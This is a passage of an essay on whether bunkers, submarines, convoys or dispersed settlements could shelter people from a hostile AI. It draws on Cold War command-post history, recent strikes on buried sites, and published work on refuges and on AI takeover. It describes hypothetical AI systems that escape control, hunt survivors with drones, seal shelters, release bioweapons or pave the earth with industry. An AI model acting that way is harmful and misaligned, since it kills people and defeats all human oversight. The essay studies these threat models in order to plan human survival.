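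The attack on Fordow shows that conventional bombs can now seriously damage a known, deeply buried site, at least when the attacker controls the air and has bombs that only one country owns. Centrifuges are delicate, so the bombs may not have needed to collapse the halls to damage them. A command post's electronics and antennas could be vulnerable in the same way.

Lalwani said that some command bunkers are much deeper, at about 700 metres underground, and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The rough formula used earlier for the deep shelters supports this, since it puts the depth at which ordinary tunnels begin to fail at about 170 metres for a one-megaton surface explosion. Better search does not help against these bunkers, whose locations may already be known, although their links to the surface would still be exposed.

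### Later attacks on buried and mobile targets

Fighting in Iran has continued to test buried sites. In September, *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) described another Iranian bunker, under Pickaxe Mountain, as an immense targeting challenge and treated work at an American test range as a possible sign of preparations to attack it. A month later, *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) used satellite images to show new building work and cleared wreckage at an underground airbase that had been attacked. Repairs help a factory or an airbase that has months to recover, but they come too late for a command post that has to send an order within half an hour.

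In Lebanon, Israel destroyed a tunnel network that the armed group Hezbollah had used as a command centre. Naharnet's *Where does Israel's destruction of underground Hezbollah base leave the group?* (2026) reports that Israeli forces captured the site and blew up the tunnels a week later, causing a magnitude 4.1 tremor. The site was only about 10 km from the Israeli border, so ground troops could reach it, unlike a bunker in the middle of Russia or the United States.

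Claims from the war in Ukraine are harder to check. *Хирургически точный удар*, published in the Russian newspaper AiF in November 2026, quoted a military expert who said a bomb had hit an underground Ukrainian base in the Rivne region. This is one side's unconfirmed account, and it gives no reliable evidence about how deep the base was or how the Russians found it.

A better-documented case is Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, described in Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks and parked them near bases as far away as the Amur region, on the Chinese border. Most of these bases housed nuclear-capable bombers. The bombers were mobile, but parking them at known airfields left them as exposed as the president's command aircraft had been at Andrews.

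The trucks are evidence that moving targets can still hide. They travelled deep into Russia while it was at war, stayed close to some of its most important bases, and went unnoticed until the drones took off. Russia was not searching for them with satellites, and they had to hide only until the attack. Still, they blended in as the planners of 1981 wanted truck-mounted command posts to do. They looked like ordinary traffic, and their operators used the Russian mobile phone network instead of a military radio.

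## Bunkers, mobile refuges and dispersal against a hostile AI

Some people expect a future attacker to be an AI system that has escaped human control, and a few have thought about where to hide from it. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, planned a bunker for the day when machines became smarter than people, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. The Cold War cases suggest an objection, which is that a bunker is a fixed target. Carried over to AI, the argument for mobility would go like this:

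1. A hostile AI could learn where fixed shelters are.
2. It could strike them accurately or seal people inside.
3. It could not search everywhere at once.
4. Groups that move or scatter would therefore outlast groups in bunkers.

This version of the argument is an inference from the Cold War record. None of the writers discussed below makes the whole argument, and those who come closest exclude the most capable kind of AI. It concerns refuges rather than command posts. A refuge is a place or vessel meant to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can help with recovery.

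### Proposals for refuges

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, described building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when survivors elsewhere could not manage without them. He thought most catastrophes would fail the second or third condition. Some would do too little damage for a refuge to matter. Others, including runaway AI and alien invasion, were "overkill" because forces that powerful would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors, though he did not discuss how they would find them.

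Beckstead also pointed out that the world already has many accidental refuges. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. One company had built 1,100 private shelters, designed to last between six months and five years. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry. He thought a purpose-built refuge might still provide more isolation and bring together in advance a group with the food, tools and skills it needed.

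Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, were more hopeful. They wanted refuges that needed nothing from the surface, with food made by chemical synthesis and pipes to carry waste heat into groundwater or ice. The pipes might also make an underground refuge harder to spot with a thermal camera, though they were not intended for that.

The case for submarines comes from Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*. The big Cold War bunkers are in known places and cannot move, they argue, whereas a submarine is built to hide and can go anywhere in the ocean. They proposed refitting an Ohio-class missile submarine when the US Navy retires it. Replacing its 24 missiles with supplies would make room for about 1,416 tonnes. At 5 kilograms per person per day, a crew of 155 could live on that for

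1,416,000 / (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days,

or five years. That is also about the longest they think a submarine could go without an overhaul in port. The longest known stay under water is only about three months.

The refit would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Putting more women, seeds and textbooks on submarines that already patrol would be cheaper. New refuge submarines would take 10 to 30 years to plan, fund and build, and Turchin and Green worry that new technologies would make them obsolete before they were ready. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019) covers remote islands, which protect mainly against smaller catastrophes and disease.

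Turchin and Green describe an AI catastrophe that a submarine crew might survive, in which a computer virus turns the world's robots, drones and self-driving cars against people. The attack would end once the machines ran out of energy and nobody was making new ones, and a submarine in a remote part of the ocean could wait for that. The submarine proposal is not meant for the greater threat of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Turchin and Green call a malicious one "always overkill".

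### Finding the bunkers and closing them

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no shelter would help against an AI trying to cause human extinction, because the AI would have every record of where people might be hiding and would use drones and satellites to track anyone not in those records.

For bunkers, this is convincing even if the AI is much less capable than A. Nobody assumes. A shelter company has a customer list, so one stolen file could reveal 1,100 sites. A bunker built in secret still needs diggers, concrete, generators and deliveries. Suppose 200 people and firms help to build and stock it, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving a trace that an AI could read and understand. The chance that at least one does is

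1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

Governments have sometimes managed to keep bunkers secret. The bunker for the US Congress, under a hotel in West Virginia, stayed secret until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. But it was built before almost every purchase and phone call left a digital record.

Records would also help an AI against mobile groups. It could learn from naval files how many submarines were at sea, and so how many it still had to find. Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time. Scattered settlements are safer in this respect because nobody has a complete list of them.

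As for the second premise, an AI would not need bombs like those that hit Fordow. A. Nobody suggests that it could collapse a strong bunker, take over its ventilation or starve the occupants. A Cold War attacker had no time for a siege, because the people inside needed only a few minutes to send an order. An AI could leave a few armed machines at the exits and wait until the food ran out. Neither depth nor extra hardening would help against that.

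All this assumes the AI has machines that can reach the site. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would doom itself, because it needs electricity and people run the power plants. That gives an AI good reason to wait, but only until robots can do the work.

### Searching for years

The third premise is true, but it matters much less than it did in the Cold War. A refuge has to stay hidden for years, rather than the perhaps half an hour that a command post needed, so the searcher does not have to look everywhere at once.

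The random-search formula from the previous section shows how large the difference is. If 1,000 drones each swept 2,000 square kilometres an hour across all the land on earth, about 149 million square kilometres, they would take 75 hours on average to find a particular group. Their chance of finding it would be 0.7 percent within half an hour and more than 99.9 percent within a month.

Those figures assume that a drone notices everything it passes over. The table relaxes that assumption for the same 1,000 drones.

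| Chance that a drone notices the group on each pass | Average time to find it | Chance that it is still hidden after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3 days | Practically zero |
| 1% | 310 days | 0.28% |
| 0.01% | 85 years | 94% |

A group could survive a long search if it were almost invisible. People living underground on stored food might manage that for a while, but farmers could not, because their fields show up in ordinary satellite pictures.

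The ocean is a better place to hide, but submarines too are more likely to be found the longer a search lasts. The 100,000 underwater drones in the previous section's example would find a submarine in five hours on average. If the search can take a year on average, 57 drones are enough. The example assumes that each drone searches a strip 10 km wide, which is generous for a quiet submarine, but even with a 1 km strip, only 570 drones would be needed.

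AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that such a search would succeed. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and most people die within hours. The few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines", "are mopped up by drones". The scenario covers this in half a sentence and does not explain how drones would find a submerged submarine. It compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Still, by then the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean, and factories were already producing a million robots a month in late 2028, so the AI could easily spare 570.

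Moving also protects a truck less against a drone than against a missile. The truck can drive away while a missile is in flight, but a drone can attack as soon as it finds the truck.

Dispersal works better. With a 1 percent chance of detection per pass, one group has almost no chance of staying hidden for five years, but if 1,000 such groups hide independently, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one does. After ten years, that chance falls below 1 percent. As with command posts, the benefit of numbers would disappear if every group failed from the same cause, such as a disease that reached every settlement or a ruined climate.

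### What the AI wants

The scenarios so far involve an AI that hunts people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares suggests it would do so because survivors might build a rival AI. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The writer A. Nobody goes further, claiming that an AI would never accept even a tiny risk from a single survivor. That is hard to believe as a general rule, because hunting has drawbacks too and, according to the same essay, small off-grid groups would pose no long-term threat.

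An AI might instead ignore survivors. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes this as a common argument in a forecasting tournament on extinction risks. Remote communities could survive a nuclear or biological attack, and an AI would have no reason to pursue them unless they started to rebuild civilization. Mobility would have little advantage against such an AI, which could find and close bunkers but would not bother to. A well-stocked bunker in an unimportant place would protect people as well as a submarine and be far more comfortable.

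The exception about rebuilding is a problem for refuges because their purpose is to rebuild. A refuge that succeeded might lead a previously indifferent AI to start hunting survivors, so the groups most likely to be left alone are those that never try to rebuild.

An AI that is indifferent to people may still kill them. AISafety.info replies to the forecasters that an AI in control of the world could expand its industry until waste heat, or the demand for materials, made the earth uninhabitable. An article in Live Science suggests that AI would prefer space, since it does best in a cold vacuum and has no use for a wet planet. Soares answers a similar suggestion by pointing to the energy stored in plants and animals, which an AI could burn to speed up its other projects. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,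 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most likely outcome. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because it is unclear whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Moving would only give a group more time if the AI's industry kept expanding. AI 2027 estimates that a fully robotic economy would double in about a year. If its factories covered 1 percent of the land and their area grew at that rate, they would cover half of it in less than six years and the rest a year later. A mobile group could keep moving to whatever land was left, and a submarine could hold out until the sea became too hot or too crowded.

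In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt is less pessimistic. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die and the chance of extinction would be around 25 percent. He attributes most of that risk to industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for them might be enough. The AI might boil the oceans and still keep some people in a shelter. One reader replied that he could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 percent.

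If Greenblatt is right, refuges would be less useful than one might expect. He expects about 65 percent of people to survive in the takeovers that do not end in extinction, so humanity's survival would not depend on a few submarine crews. If an AI kept people in its own shelter, their survival would depend on the AI's choice, and a group that had hidden too well might not be rescued.

### An attack that ends

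AISafety.info also allows for a takeover that someone stops partway through, and mobile refuges look most useful in this case. Turchin and Green describe one example, a robot virus, and Greenblatt mentions another, failed takeover attempts that kill many people.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed the AI 2027 scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), writing that death by bioweapon was "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with air filters and sensors. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that events might look more like a messy war than a clean strike. But he thought people would probably still lose, because misaligned AIs would already control the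 companies and AIs able to build the defences. Buterin's argument depends on at least one capable AI siding with humans, in which case a refuge might only have to last as long as the war.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the attack has a constant chance of ending, at a rate of s per year, and the AI finds and destroys a given refuge at a rate of d per year. If the refuge has supplies for L years, the chance that the attack ends while its people are still safe inside is

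s/(s + d) × (1 − exp(−(s + d)L)).

The inputs below are illustrative, apart from the submarines' supplies.

| Refuge | Average time until the AI destroys it | Supplies | Chance of success if the attack lasts 1 year on average | If it lasts 20 years on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known bunker | 1 month | 1 year | 8% | 0.4% |
| Submarine on an ordinary patrol | 2 years | 3 months | 21% | 1% |
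| Refitted submarine | 2 years | 5 years | 67% | 9% |

The submarines do better than the bunker in every case, so the mobility argument's conclusion holds here. Extra food makes as much difference as hiding does. If nobody ever stops the AI, s and every figure in the last two columns are zero.

The argument therefore applies only to an AI that is hostile enough to hunt people and capable enough to find and close bunkers, but that someone or something stops before it finishes searching. A runaway military system might fit that description, as might an AI that attacked before it could maintain its own machines, but a superintelligence in full control does not.

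### Years instead of minutes

Looking Glass only had to stay in the air long enough to pass on one order, but a refuge has to protect its people until they can live safely outside.

A command post that could survive an attack also helped to deter one, because the Soviets had to expect retaliation. A submarine full of seeds and textbooks couldn't retaliate, so it wouldn't deter a hostile AI, and it might even give an AI worried about future rivals a reason to attack.

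Refuges might get too little warning, as the president's aircraft might have. In AI 2027, biological weapons infect almost everyone before there is any sign of an attack, so people who ran to a bunker at the first alarm would bring the disease with them. Only those already sealed inside, or at sea since before the release, would have a chance. WSEG said in 1960 that alternate command posts needed permanent crews. A refuge would need one too, and its crew would have to rotate without bringing in an infection.

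Vehicles depend on supplies and communications that an AI might control. Turchin and Green see an advantage in submarines being cut off from computer viruses most of the time. But an AI could tamper with the software, spare parts and food that a submarine takes on in port. The crew also expects to obey orders from shore, so an AI that had taken over a navy's communications could order the submarine home without finding it.

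Convoys have a more basic difficulty, because the truck posts proposed in 1981 depended on ordinary traffic for cover. After a catastrophe there would be no such traffic, and the only moving truck for miles would be easy to pick out. Fuel is also a problem, since a truck that drives 50 km a day and burns 30 litres per 100 km needs about 27,000 litres over five years.

### Five kinds of refuge

The table compares how well the options would protect people from an AI that hunts survivors. The endurance figures for bunkers and submarines come from Beckstead and from Turchin and Green. The other entries are mostly inferences from their work and from the Cold War cases.

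| Refuge | Discovery | Endurance | Dependence on networks | Capacity to rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known bunker | Certain | Six months to five years | Low once stocked, if its controls are offline | Good, with room for people and tools |
| Secret bunker | Likely, through records of its construction | Six months to five years | Low once stocked, but deliveries could expose it | Good |
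| Submarine | Slow, though navies know how many there are | Three months, or up to five years after a refit | High before sailing, and again when it needs repairs | Moderate, once the crew comes ashore |
| Moving convoy | Quick once other traffic stops | Weeks or months | High, for fuel, parts and perhaps navigation | Poor |
| Many small settlements | Likely for each, less likely for all | Indefinite if they can grow food | Low | Good at living off the land, poor at restoring industry |

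Of these, submarines hide best and settlements last longest. The convoy, the most direct descendant of the Cold War truck posts, is the worst in almost every respect.

A secret bunker might be a better refuge than a submarine if its builders left no trace of it, since it would have more room and would not need an overhaul. PYTHON's groups also relied on secrecy.

Rebuilding a population requires enough survivors. Turchin and Green cite evidence that groups of around 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas, so the 155 people aboard an Ohio-class submarine might be enough. They also cite a rule of thumb from ecology that a population needs at least 50 breeding members to survive a bottleneck and 500 to last in the long term. One submarine meets the first figure if it has enough women aboard, but not the second, and a family on a remote farm meets neither.

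Dispersal also works against the main benefit Beckstead saw in refuges, keeping skilled people and supplies together in one place. Splitting 500 people into 50 groups of ten makes it more likely that some survive, but each group may lack a doctor or anyone who can repair a pump. Beckstead adds that peoples who already live without modern industry might survive well but never rebuild it.

### Knowing when to come out

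Scattered groups would eventually have to send signals to find one another. If each radio message carries a 2 percent risk of giving away the sender's position, as in the earlier example, a group that sends one message a week for five years has a 99.5 percent chance of being located. Silence is much safer, but a silent group cannot trade, find marriage partners for its children or learn that the danger has passed.

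PYTHON's planners intended dispersed groups to wait about 30 days and then gather at a place agreed in advance. Refuges could do the same, provided that nobody stored the plan on a computer. But 30 days was a reasonable guess at how long a nuclear attack and the worst of the fallout would last, and there is no similar estimate of how long a hostile AI would remain a threat. A group that came out too early could lead the machines to everyone else at the meeting place.

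The survivors also could not trust what they heard. Leaders in a Cold War bunker could have believed a familiar voice on the radio, but an AI could imitate that voice and announce that the war was over. To check, someone would have to go outside and stay there until the others were sure that nothing had followed the scout back.
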